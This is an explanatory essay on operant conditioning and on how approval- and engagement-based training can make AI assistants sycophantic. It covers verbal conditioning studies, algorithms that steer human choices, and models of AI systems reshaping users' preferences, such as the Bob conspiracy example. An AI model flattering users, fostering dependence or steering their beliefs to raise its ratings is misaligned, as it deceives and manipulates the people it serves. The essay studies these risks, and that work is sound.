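# How AI assistants can shape users' behaviour through reward, and when that is therapy or manipulation

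## Reinforcement, and how chatbots learn from their users

Companies train AI assistants such as ChatGPT partly on human approval. People judge the replies, and training makes the kinds they rate highly more common. The replies also affect the people who read them. Praise may encourage a writer to share another draft, and comfort may bring a worried user back the next night. Therapists and teachers produce effects like these on purpose, to help people build habits they want, but an assistant might produce them without anyone having planned it. Judging how far that happens, and when it amounts to therapy or manipulation, requires understanding both the psychology of reward and how engineers train chatbots.

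### How consequences change behaviour

Operant conditioning is learning from the consequences of one's actions. Edward Thorndike published its basic rule, the law of effect, in 1911. Under this law, actions tend to recur if their results are satisfying and become less frequent if their results are unpleasant. B. F. Skinner built an experimental science on this rule. His rats and pigeons spent part of the day in a chamber, the "Skinner box", where pressing a lever or pecking a disk released food and a recorder counted every response.

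A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. Positive reinforcement adds something. For example, a child who gets a toy for tidying a bedroom tidies it more often. Negative reinforcement removes something unpleasant. OpenStax's *6.3 Operant Conditioning*, part of a psychology textbook, gives the example of a car that beeps until the driver fastens the seatbelt. Because buckling up stops the noise, the driver is more likely to do it next time. People often confuse negative reinforcement with punishment, which makes a behaviour less frequent.

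Reinforcement is defined by its effect on behaviour, not by pleasure. According to *Empirical Law from Science and Human Behavior*, an extract from Skinner's 1953 book, the only way to find out whether an event is reinforcing is to count how often a person does something, make the event depend on doing it, and see whether the count changes. Skinner had little faith in asking people, because they may never notice what keeps them doing something. It is more convincing to see the behaviour start and stop as the supposed reinforcer is introduced and removed, because an unrelated cause is unlikely to match that timing.

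Newman, Roscoe and Schaefer (2026), in *Generality of a Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessment*, ran this kind of test on social attention with two autistic teenagers at a residential school. The boys first chose between pairs of photographs showing forms of attention, and the experimenter gave them the one they picked. One boy picked head rubs in about 92% of the trials that offered them and eye contact in only 22%. The other preferred an interaction called "copy me". Both could choose praise, but neither chose it most. The boys then touched targets on a board. In some phases touching earned nothing, while in others each touch of one target brought a few seconds of attention and a comparison target still earned nothing. Even the less preferred forms of attention worked as reinforcers when the favourite was unavailable. A study of two boys cannot show what reinforces people in general, but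 any claim that chatbot praise is a reinforcer needs this design. Someone who writes to a flattering assistant every day may do so because it fixes their spreadsheets. Evidence that the flattery is a reinforcer would have to show that the person writes more than in a period without it, or more than similar people whose assistant doesn't flatter them.

Reinforcement can also build new behaviour. Shaping means reinforcing steps that come progressively closer to a target. For example, parents might praise a child for putting away one toy, then only for putting away five, then only for tidying the whole room. Shaping can also be unintentional, as when a busy parent who answers only when the child gets louder gradually teaches the child to shout. When reinforcement stops, the behaviour declines, which psychologists call extinction. For instance, most people eventually stop ringing a friend who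 never picks up.

How long that takes depends on the schedule of reinforcement, the rule that decides which instances of a behaviour earn a reward. A factory that pays a worker for every tenth item uses a fixed schedule. A slot machine uses a variable one, so the player cannot tell which pull will pay, and OpenStax describes the result as a high and steady rate of play. Schedules can also be based on time. A patient whose hospital pump allows one dose of painkiller an hour has no reason to press the button early, whereas restaurant staff who earn a bonus at surprise inspections have a reason to keep the place clean all week. Rewarding every instance is the quickest way to teach a new behaviour, but behaviour that was rewarded only occasionally lasts much longer once the rewards end.

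### How approval trains a chatbot

A language model starts out by learning to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. That gives it a great deal of knowledge and no settled manner of answering. Much of the manner comes from a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the standard recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022, into three steps:

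1. Developers train the model on examples of questions with good answers, until it responds like an assistant.
2. People compare different replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any reply a single score, in effect a prediction of how much people would like it.
3. The assistant generates many replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

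That score is the training signal, which the system is trained to increase. Engineers call it a reward, but it acts on the model, whereas a reinforcer in the sense used here acts on the user.

The reward model can only learn what its judges preferred. As Lambert points out, the winning reply in a comparison need not be correct; it only has to look better than the alternatives. If judges favour long answers, or answers that agree with them, the scores will favour those answers too, even though no one wrote that into the instructions. Training can therefore introduce sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

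Paid workers supply much of the preference data for the best-known models, and other AI models supply some. A good deal of present-day training instead rewards answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and approval plays no part in it. Users contribute through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and through occasional requests to choose between two replies. Some companies use these ratings to train later models, and others use them only to compare models. OpenAI has done both. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists "do users like them" among the criteria used to score replies in training, alongside correctness and safety, and describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a signal based on thumbs data. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please, and concluded that user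 feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, partly blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

When live users rate a chatbot's answers with a thumbs-up, the person rating the answer is necessarily the person who asked the question. In paid comparisons, different people can do the two jobs, and Lambert records it as an open question whether they should, in order to reduce sycophancy.

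### From ratings to engagement

A practical drawback of ratings is that users have to click to give them. Users also leave other traces, intentionally or not, when they ask for a reply again, close the tab or send an angry message, and Lambert mentions all of these as possible sources of feedback. Another source is engagement, meaning measured use such as conversation length, return visits or subscription renewal. Switching to engagement takes very little engineering, because developers can keep the same training method and have the reward model predict whether the user will return tomorrow instead of whether a person would prefer the reply.

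*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes one such substitution. The researchers trained a reward model on a million conversations with Meta's assistant, a tenth of which had drawn a "love" reaction, to predict the chance that a reply would get one. High-scoring replies tended to be warm and empathetic, and many were farewells. The model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and the researchers judged it useful at most for tone. A love reaction is a deliberate click, so it is closer to a rating than to a measure of engagement. The farewells suggest that training for love reactions would conflict with training for longer conversations when a user is ready to leave, so not every user signal rewards an assistant for keeping people talking.

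Users' behaviour is also hard to interpret. A closed tab may mean that the answer was useless or that it was all the user needed. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), an experiment on a small model that learns from feedback while in use, uses another language model to score the user's reaction from 0 for a wrong result to 100 for an exactly right one. In its customer-service tests, the scoring model's input also includes whether the customer replied or left the session. A later version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict, and sets aside silence, sarcasm and thanks for mere effort. This precaution is sensible, but it also shows how many judgements about what users mean are needed to produce a score.

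Engagement can shape an assistant even when it isn't a training signal, because a company that trains several versions and releases the one people use most is selecting for engagement. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small group of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between replies and their patterns of use. In April 2025 the company released an update because the results of this test were favourable, although some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

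### One exchange, followed from both sides

Suppose a man has sent his manager a blunt email and cannot stop thinking about it. Late at night he pastes it into a chatbot and asks whether he is going to lose his job. The chatbot replies that the email sounds professional and that managers rarely dwell on such things. He feels relieved, taps the thumbs-up and goes to bed. Two days later a colleague doesn't return his greeting, and he goes back to the chatbot for reassurance before lunch.

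His behaviour is asking for reassurance, and the consequence is relief. If he now asks more often because asking makes the anxiety stop, this is negative reinforcement, as with the seatbelt alarm. The relief arrives in seconds, and *Using Functional Analysis as a Framework to Guide Individualized Treatment*, a paper on treating the loss of motivation in psychiatric patients, notes that immediate consequences have a stronger effect on new learning. He has learned that the chatbot makes the feeling go away, but nothing about his manager or whether the worry would have passed by morning. *Addiction spectrum disorder*, a 2026 review, argues that escape from bad feelings may drive addiction at least as much as reward does. The review is about drugs and compulsive behaviours, so applying it to a worried man with a chatbot is an extrapolation, though clinicians have begun to report reassurance seeking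 of this sort.

The thumbs-up changes nothing by itself, and the model that answers him two days later may be the same one. But the company might pool his click with those of many other users and train a reward model on them. If relieved people tend to click, quick and confident comfort will then earn high scores, and the next version of the assistant will offer more of it. The data record how he felt at eleven at night, but not whether he kept his job. A more careful reply might have pointed to the one sentence likely to offend and suggested a short apology. That could well have served him better, but it would have left him anxious for longer and perhaps less inclined to press the button. Across many users, even a small difference in approval is enough to influence training.

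So the replies change what users do, and what users approve of changes the replies. The man's habits can shift within a week, but the model changes only when the company trains a new version, which then answers everybody, including people who wanted a straight opinion of their email. The process counts as shaping in the strict sense only if the assistant also responds differently to different things he does. If it answers his practical questions with a short list and his confessions of worry with three warm paragraphs, he may move by small steps towards confiding in it, even though nobody at the company chose that direction for him.

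The loop can fail at several points, each of which could be measured. He may be asking more often only because he is having a bad week. Relieved users may not bother to rate. The company may keep ratings out of training, or may give more weight to signals for accuracy. OpenAI believes that its main training signal had been limiting sycophancy until the April changes weakened that signal.

### The comparison with a Skinner box

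Morgan and Ackerman (2026), in *Co-Creative Vulnerability*, think this loop is already operating. They liken a chatbot's affirmation to what game designers call "juicy feedback", the lights, sounds and cries of "Nice job" that follow a player's every move, and they trace both back to the Skinner box. They consider lavish praise especially potent feedback because many users take the AI for a superior intellect and give its compliments extra weight. Companies need to show investors that use is growing, and in Morgan and Ackerman's account the system keeps the conversation going after the user's task is done. They suspect that people doing creative work are the most exposed, because sharing half-formed ideas means lowering one's guard.

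Others have described much the same pattern. In *New Paper on ChatGPT’s “Praise/Prompt Envelope” and How It Keeps You Talking*, Grosser presents a reading of ChatGPT's interface, written with Søren Pold, which finds that ChatGPT routinely affirms users and nudges them to continue. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), which Morgan and Ackerman cite, describes "positive reinforcement cycles" in which each validating turn encourages the next, aided by the lack of a natural stopping point and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations.

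Morgan and Ackerman's position paper contains no data from users, and it ends by proposing studies that would compare creative tasks with plain factual questions. Its central claim, that affirmation reinforces use, is therefore a hypothesis. By Skinner's standard, it remains one until somebody varies the affirmation and measures how use changes.

The comparison with slot machines is also imperfect. Slot machines hold players through unpredictable rewards, but Morgan and Ackerman describe the chatbot's tone as *consistently* encouraging. Praise for every message is more like a pellet for every lever press, which teaches quickly but produces behaviour that fades sooner once the pellets stop. The praise may lose its effect even while it continues, since *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* argues that reinforcers can weaken with repetition. The unpredictable reward may instead be the occasional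 startlingly good reply, but then praise would not be the concern. The claim that the system aims to hold on to users regardless of their interests also goes beyond what at least one company has disclosed. In its account of its training, OpenAI mentions whether users like the replies, but it mentions patterns of use only when describing pre-launch tests.

The underlying complaint in the comparison, that the company's goals and the user's have diverged, does not depend on the reward schedule. It also suggests that clinics and casinos, which can both give rewards, differ in whose goals the rewards serve. *Using Functional Analysis as a Framework to Guide Individualized Treatment* holds that patients need to help set up their own reinforcement plan, partly to make it transparent to them and partly to make the rewards meaningful. As a working definition, therapy shapes a person's behaviour towards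 goals they have chosen or accepted, by methods they know about and can refuse, whereas manipulation shapes it towards someone else's goals, by methods they do not notice or would reject if they understood them.

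## Laboratory experiments on rewarding what people say and choose

In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists ran several hundred experiments on "verbal conditioning", testing whether people say certain kinds of thing more often when another person rewards them for it, usually with a nod or a murmur. More recently, researchers have used algorithms to give the rewards.

### Agreeing with a friend's opinions

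In the experiment closest to an everyday chat, reported in *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* (1955), Verplanck had 17 students from a Harvard psychology course hold ordinary conversations with 24 people, mainly friends and roommates, who did not know they were in an experiment. Most of the conversations took place in student rooms, and the topics included holidays, Marxism and Liberace. While talking, each student tallied the other person's statements with marks that looked like doodles, and separately counted those that began with a phrase such as "I think" or "I believe".

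Each conversation had three ten-minute parts. With 17 of the 24 people, the student began by just listening, and asked "What did you say?" if the conversation slowed. In the second part the student responded to every opinion by agreeing with it or paraphrasing it. In the third the student disagreed with every opinion or stopped responding. Opinions made up a median of 32% of statements in the first part, 56% in the second and 33% in the third. With the other seven people, the student agreed, then stayed silent, then agreed again, to check whether opinions just become more common as a conversation goes on. Their median share went from 57% to 30% and back to 60%. All 24 people offered a larger share of opinions when the student agreed or paraphrased, and 21 offered a smaller share when the student stopped doing so.

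Agreement changed what people said but hardly affected how much they talked. The median speaker made 5.3 statements a minute at first, 5.7 during reinforcement and 5.2 afterwards. If chatbots have the same effect, an agreeable assistant could draw out more opinions or worries without making conversations longer, and a company that tracked only conversation length would miss the change.

Paraphrase, which chatbots also use a great deal, was the less consistent reinforcer, producing both the smallest and the largest changes. Verplanck saw no sign that anyone had realised what was happening, although some people became angry in the third part, and seven left or fell silent before it ended. Verplanck also described the experiment to an acquaintance, who promptly tried it on him and succeeded without his noticing.

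Greenspoon (1955), in *The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds on the frequency of two responses*, used a simpler task. People said whatever single words came to mind, and the experimenter murmured "mm-hmm" after every plural noun. They said more plural nouns than a control group did. When the experimenter responded with a disapproving "huh-uh" instead, people said fewer of them.

*Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants* (Wilson and Verplanck, 1956) reported the same result with 13 of 14 people, whose rate of saying plural nouns rose by a median of 95%. Some experimenters said "mm-hmm" or "good", while others made a show of writing the word down, and both methods worked. Rewarding words about travel or living things also worked. Wilson and Verplanck concluded that Greenspoon's effect was easy to reproduce.

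### When others repeated the conversation experiment

Verplanck's student experimenters knew what result to expect, decided for themselves what counted as an opinion, and kept the only record. Only one used a tape recorder. Verplanck considered the possibility that they had made up their data but rejected it "without hesitation".

Azrin, Holz, Ulrich and Goldiamond (1961) repeated the experiment with 19 student experimenters. Only two managed to follow the procedure, and there were signs that some of the others had invented part or all of their results. The researchers then tried four experienced experimenters, none of whom could finish. All 12 of the people they talked to walked out within ten minutes when the experimenter showed no reaction to anything they said. Ulrich later tried again with 151 student experimenters. About one in five completed the procedure, and their data showed no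 significant effect of giving or withdrawing reinforcement.

These failures are strong evidence against Verplanck's figures but weaker evidence against reinforcement itself, because people can barely sit through a friendly conversation without contributing to it, as the procedure required. Experimenters who worked in interview rooms had more success, often by asking questions to keep the talk going. In one set of taped interviews with 70 students around 1970, a trained experimenter counted opinions with a foot switch, and independent listeners counted them again from the tapes. The two counts agreed almost perfectly, and opinions became more frequent when the experimenter responded to each one. The effect therefore seems real in some settings, but it is unlikely to appear in 24 out of 24 people.

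The effect also depends on the words used. Hildum and Brown found that saying "good" changed people's stated attitudes towards an educational philosophy, while "mm-hmm" had no effect. Other experimenters found no difference between the two, or no effect from either. Results for counselling-style interviews were also mixed, but Truax later looked for the same process in recordings of real therapy. An experimenter cannot assume that a friendly noise is a reinforcer, just as Newman and colleagues could not assume that praise was one for their two teenagers.

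### Whether people notice

Greenspoon excluded from the analysis anyone who could explain what the "mm-hmm" was for, and the remaining people still said more plural nouns. Of the 31 studies in Krasner's 1958 review, only two had negative results for unaware people. If these findings are right, approval can change what people say without giving them a chance to object.

Sceptics thought the experimenters had not questioned participants carefully enough about whether they had noticed the connection between their responses and the rewards. Levin, and later Spielberger and Levin, began with four general questions of the usual kind, and found that people who seemed unaware from their answers had learned. They then asked more specific questions and found that many of these people had worked out the connection. Those who still seemed unaware had learned no more than the control group. Greenspoon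 replied that detailed questioning can itself lead people to the answer.

Wrong guesses complicate matters further, because acting on one can still earn approval. When Wilson and Verplanck rewarded travel words or words for living things with approval, 13 of 15 people noticed, but 10 of those 13 could not name the right category. Five of the ten had a narrower or overlapping idea, such as "geographic locations". Someone who thinks the experimenter likes place names will say many of them and receive plenty of approval, yet a strict scorer would class that person as unaware. Adams had raised this problem in a 1957 review, and Dulany later found that most people who learned had taken the experimenter's murmur as a cue to stay on the same topic.

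Two later experiments were designed to meet these objections. In *The Role of Awareness in Verbal Learning*, Bulgarella (1965) gave people a monotonous task and rewarded a particular response with a break and a recorded joke. After a long and specific interview, Bulgarella removed everyone who had realised that the response earned the break. One group of the remaining people still made the rewarded response significantly more often than the control group.

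Rosenfeld and Baer suspected the standard set-up was to blame, since anyone sitting opposite a psychologist is likely to look for a hidden rule. So they reversed the roles. An interviewer believed he was the experimenter, and his task was to reinforce a certain movement in the person he was interviewing. That person was the real experimenter, and used the movement to reward one of the interviewer's verbal prompts over another. The interviewer's preference between the prompts reversed seven times as the rewards changed.

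A human accomplice may still give cues through tone or timing, so Rosenfeld and Baer, in *Unbiased and unnoticed verbal conditioning* (1970), replaced the interviewee with recorded speech. Two people, who again thought they were running the study, made requests to the recording. It answered smoothly when they worded a request one way and haltingly when they worded it another. The smooth answers reinforced the wording that produced them, and neither person noticed. This is the best evidence for the unnoticed effect because it removes both the experimenter's bias and the participant's reason to look for a rule. But with two participants, it can show only that the effect is possible.

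Later reviewers mostly sided with the sceptics. Brewer concluded in 1974 that there was no convincing evidence that adults could be conditioned without awareness. Shanks and St. John reached a similar conclusion about unconscious learning in general in 1994, because many tests of awareness had missed knowledge that people were using. Verplanck regretted the whole argument. In *Verbal concept “Mediators” as simple operants*, he complains that the standard experiments confused whether people had identified the right category with whether "mm-hmm" remained rewarding.

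People who noticed the reward could still be influenced by it. Wilson and Verplanck saw no striking difference between the behaviour of those who noticed and those who did not. One person told them, "I knew you liked cities, states, and countries, and so I said them." Ekman, Krasner and Ullmann told half their participants in advance that an "mm-hmm" would follow emotional words. Participants who believed that the task measured their personal problems then used fewer emotional words, while those who believed it measured their empathy used more. People who know about a reward may cooperate with it or resist it, depending on what they think it is for. Telling users that an assistant rewards certain kinds of talk could therefore have either effect.

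### Unpredictable rewards in animals and people

The claim that chatbots work like slot machines draws on a large body of animal research, much of it set out in Ferster and Skinner's *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957). Pigeons peck fast, with few pauses, on a variable-ratio schedule, which gives food after an unpredictable number of pecks, just as a slot machine pays out after an unpredictable number of plays. They peck steadily but more slowly on a variable-interval schedule, which gives food for the first peck after an unpredictable wait. The difference remains even when experimenters make food arrive equally often on both schedules. Pecking twice as fast brings twice as much food on the ratio schedule but hardly any more on the interval schedule, where a short pause makes the next peck more likely to produce food.

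Behaviour that was rewarded only occasionally usually lasts longer after the food stops, because a bird used to long gaps between rewards takes longer to notice that they have stopped. The rule has exceptions. Nevin showed that when the same pigeon alternates between a schedule that gives food often and one that gives it rarely, its pecking often declines less, relative to its starting rate, on the schedule that gives food often.

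People sometimes behave the same way. Lewis and Duncan (1956) let students play a rigged slot machine for small sums for as long as they liked. The less often the machine had paid at the start, the longer they kept playing after it stopped paying.

On other schedules, adults often behave very differently from pigeons. If food is available once a minute, an animal typically pauses after eating and responds faster as the minute runs out. Many adults either press a button rapidly throughout or wait and press once or twice at the end. Lowe, Beasty and Bentall (1983) found that babies who could not yet talk followed the animal pattern, which suggests adults act on rules they have put into words.

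Catania, Matthews and Shimoff tested this idea in 1982 by rewarding what students wrote about a task. The students earned points, worth money, by pressing two buttons. One button paid on a ratio schedule, which favours fast pressing, and the other on an interval schedule. Between rounds, the students completed sentences such as "The way to earn points with the left button is to...". The researchers gave extra points for guesses that came increasingly close to a particular answer, such as "press slowly". The students then pressed at the speed they had written down, even when the schedule would normally produce the opposite. Telling students what to write had a much less consistent effect.

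This experiment may be more relevant to chatbots than the slot machine is, because it suggests that rewarding what people say about how to act can also change how they act. An assistant that responded warmly when a user said they were helpless without advice might also change how that user behaves outside the conversation. But the students were pressing buttons for money, so the result may not carry over.

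Conversation itself offers another test of how far animal findings apply. In 1961 Herrnstein described a regularity that psychologists call the matching relation. When an animal can choose between two sources of food, its share of responses to each is roughly equal to the share of rewards that each provides:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = r₁ / (r₁ + r₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the rates of responding to the two options, and r₁ and r₂ are the rates of reward from them. If the relation applied to talk, someone who got three-quarters of their approval from one of two listeners would direct about three-quarters of their talk to that listener. Conger and Killeen (1974) reported roughly this result in an experiment that is still widely cited.

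In *Allocation of speech in conversation* (2017), Simon and Baum repeated the experiment with nine German speakers. Each spent two 90-minute sessions with two partners who voiced approval on variable-interval schedules. In one session, the partners voiced approval only when the participant was making eye contact. Contrary to matching, people talked more to the partner who said less. A quiet partner leaves more silence to fill, and filling it may matter more to a speaker than a few extra words of approval. A chatbot answers everything at length, so the length of its answers could affect users' speech, apart from any praise.

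All this weakens the slot-machine comparison. Unpredictable rewards can make people persist, as the students at the rigged machine showed, but the schedule alone does not predict what an adult will do. A user who believes that good answers depend on careful wording might keep rewriting a question, while one who thinks they are a matter of luck might press "regenerate" or give up. Researchers could test the comparison by giving two groups the same number of excellent replies, spaced evenly for one and unpredictably for the other, and measuring who comes back more often. If the second group did, that would suggest that unpredictability itself keeps people returning.

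### Algorithms that decide which choice pays

An algorithm can adjust rewards to each person as it goes along, whereas an experimenter who says "mm-hmm" follows a fixed rule. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan built such an algorithm in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They trained a neural network on records of people's choices to predict what a person would do next. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first network's choices towards a target, and tested the adversary on real people.

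In the main task, people chose between two options 100 times, and some choices won a reward. The adversary's gowas to get them to choose one option, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign 25 rewards to each option, so it could control only when the rewards were available. When a person seemed certain to choose the target on the next turn, the adversary could assign one of the other option's rewards to that turn, and the person would never see it. This made the target seem more rewarding, although both options had the same number of rewards. People chose the target about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without steering.

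The method also worked on other tasks. In one, people had to press a key when they saw one symbol and hold back when they saw another. The adversary arranged the order of the symbols so that people made about a quarter more mistakes. In a trust game, the person acted as an investor who sent play money to a partner and hoped to get some back. The adversary played the partner and successfully pursued whichever goal the researchers gave it, either to make as much money as it could or to even out the two players' earnings. Whether the method was harmful depended on the goal the researchers chose.

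Dan and Loewenstein ran a competition on a similar problem. Academic teams designed reward schedules for a task with 100 choices between two options, again with 25 rewards for each option. The winning schedule was the one that pushed real participants furthest towards the target option. Some teams relied on psychological principles, such as the power of first impressions. Others used mathematical models of learning to calculate a schedule, which Dan and Loewenstein call "choice engineering".

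Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein report the results in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025). The most effective schedule came from CATIE, a mathematical model in which people choose by a mix of repeating their last choice out of inertia, following recent trends, exploring, and recalling what happened the last time events took a similar course. At least in this task, a good model of the person was more useful than good intuition.

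A chatbot company has far more records of behaviour than these researchers had, but its problem is harder. The laboratory algorithms worked with two buttons and a reward that everyone recognised as one. In open conversation, the company would first have to find out which replies a given user finds rewarding and define the behaviour it wanted more of. Engagement is easy to define, which is one reason to pay attention when a company trains its chatbot on it.

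### From half an hour to several months

Short experiments are good at establishing cause because the experimenter controls the reward. They also show that people respond to very small incentives. Nobody paid Verplanck's speakers for their opinions, and the most effective schedules in the choice tasks offered the same number of rewards on each side.

We can learn much less from these experiments about how long such effects last. Verplanck noted that ten minutes was too short for the effect on most people's stated opinions to fade fully after reinforcement stopped, and too short for anyone to tire of being agreed with. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for six months has time to get bored with its compliments. That person also has time to form habits, stop asking friends for advice, or come to value the chatbot's good opinion, none of which can happen in a 30-minute session.

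The low stakes matter too. In the two-button tasks, people lost little by going along with the algorithm, because the target was as good as the alternative. They might have resisted if the alternative had been plainly better. Verplanck's speakers seldom discussed anything they cared about deeply, and he suspected that strong feelings would make the effect larger and slower to fade. The man who keeps asking a chatbot about his email cares a great deal, but he will also learn from his manager whether the chatbot was right. Laboratory tasks rarely include that kind of feedback. It could break his habit, while silence from the manager could strengthen it.

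Participants in a laboratory also tend to stay until the end out of politeness or for payment, while a chatbot user can leave at any moment. Twelve people walked out on Azrin's silent experimenters, which suggests that people soon stop talking to a listener who doesn't respond. An assistant with no warmth would therefore be a poor comparison for a flattering one. A fairer test would compare the flattering assistant with one that is equally responsive and helpful but agrees only when the user is right, and would follow both groups of users for months.

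## Mathematical models and training runs with simulated users

In most of the laboratory experiments, the approval followed a fixed rule and only the people changed. A chatbot trained on its users' ratings changes too. Researchers have studied this change mathematically and by training small models on ratings from simulated users. Simulation lets them study outcomes that would be unethical to produce in real people.

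### How training multiplies a small preference

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on one popular training method, derives what happens if training perfectly balances high scores against the penalty for drifting from the starting model:

new probability of a reply = original probability × exp(r/β) ÷ Z

Here r is the reply's score from the reward model, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from where the assistant started. The smaller β is, the more the scores can change the assistant. Z is the sum of all the multiplied probabilities, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

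Suppose an assistant answers a certain question with flattery 10% of the time and honestly 90% of the time. Flattering replies score 0.8, honest ones score 0.6, and β is 0.1. The weight for flattery is 0.1 × e⁸, or about 298, and the weight for honesty is 0.9 × e⁶, or about 363. Flattery's new share is 298 out of 661, or 45%. If the company starts a second round from this assistant, with the same scores and β, flattery reaches 86%.

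Only the gap between the scores matters. The gap of 0.2 divided by β is 2, so each round multiplies the odds of flattery by e², about 7.4. If β were 1, a single round would raise flattery only to 12%. In the usual kind of reward model, a gap of 0.2 means that people choose the flattering reply in only 55% of comparisons. Training can therefore turn a slight preference among raters into an assistant that flatters almost everyone who asks.

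The formula multiplies the starting model's probability of giving each reply, so it cannot produce a reply that the starting model would never give. Real training only approximates the formula. A company would also normally collect new ratings between rounds, which might correct the bias or repeat it.

### When approval makes an assistant more sycophantic

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to work out when training increases agreement with a user's false belief. They divide the possible replies into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. The change in the share of agreeing replies is

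p₁ × p₀ × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

where p₁ and p₀ are the original shares of agreeing and correcting replies, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/β) in each group. In the worked example this comes to 0.1 × 0.9 × (2,981 − 403) ÷ 661, or 35 percentage points, which is the rise from 10% to 45%. Sycophancy increases whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, p₁ is close to zero and there is little for training to amplify.

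Under weak training pressure, sycophancy rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. Under strong pressure, a few exceptional replies can matter more than the average. Suppose honest replies still score 0.6, while 99 in 100 flattering replies score only 0.5 and the other one scores 1.2. Flattery now has the lower average, but with β at 0.1 it still rises from 10% to 33% of replies, because training makes the rare high-scoring reply much more common.

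Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in scores to how human raters judge an agreeing reply against a correcting one. A majority for agreement isn't always enough to make the reward model favour it. If agreement narrowly wins nine comparisons in ten but loses the tenth by 99 votes to 1, the model can end up favouring correction.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies to choose from grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where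 the scores favoured agreement and fell on the others. Approval training can therefore make an assistant more honest on some questions and more sycophantic on others.

Lambert left open whether the person who asks a question should also rate the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having the same person do both makes the bias worse, because someone who holds a false belief tends to prefer a reply that supports it, but they did not test this.

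Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in flattery is β × ln(m₁/m₀). In the worked example this is 0.2, the same as the gap between the scores. Flattery then stays at 10%, and the rest of the training changes as little as possible. In practice, developers would need to know which of a user's beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably, including agreement conveyed through selective emphasis. Training might also teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues prove that the correction is optimal in theory but do not train a model with it. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a simpler penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy.

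The correction also doesn't reduce sycophancy that was already there, and there may be a lot of it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. They ran three tests on each version to see whether it abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and protected users' self-image when giving advice. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the advice test, the three models' average score rose from 47% to 78% during the earlier stage, in which a model imitates examples of good answers, and preference training then left it almost unchanged.

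These results fit the theory better than the paper's title suggests. If agreement scores higher on some questions and correction scores higher on others, the effects can largely cancel out. The three models also went through preference training only once, whereas the danger in the worked example comes from repeating it with the same bias. But the findings weaken the common assumption that approval is the main source of sycophancy, and suggest that a company could stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and still have a flattering assistant.

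### Which version of the user should judge?

The discussion so far has treated the user's preferences as fixed while the assistant learns to satisfy them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its opening example, Alice has health problems, so she asks an assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up eating badly but content, an outcome that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

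In a second example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and would rate being shown one at −100. If he sees one, he becomes a believer and rates each one after that at +100. Showing him none scores zero. For a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories totals −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three, so its best strategy over three or more steps is to convert him.

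Letting the original Bob judge everything would prevent this. But if Bob had already been a believer when the system learned his preferences, the same rule would make the system keep him a believer and pull him back if he began to change his mind. Relying on a person's original wishes can also make them miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that followed his original wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there.

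Letting the final Bob judge is even worse, because only his opinion after he has been converted counts, and any method of converting him is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary approval training comes closest to this rule, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

They compare eight such rules. Some use the preferences the person would have developed without the system as the standard, or forbid any departure from that natural course. Others look only one step ahead, or treat one version of the person as the authority. The most cautious rule, which they propose themselves, allows the system to act only if every possible version of the person would prefer the result to having no system, so in Bob's case the system does nothing. All eight rules either leave room for unwanted influence or risk restricting the system so much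 that it isn't useful.

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that maximises only the next click gains nothing by spending weeks changing someone's opinions, but it can gain a lot by serving clickbait. Planning further ahead can take into account that clickbait eventually drives people away, which is one reason YouTube explored it. But it also lets the system gain from slow forms of influence. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that a system maximising the sum of ratings as they are given will influence a person if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person would give higher ratings in the long run than the unchanged person ever could.

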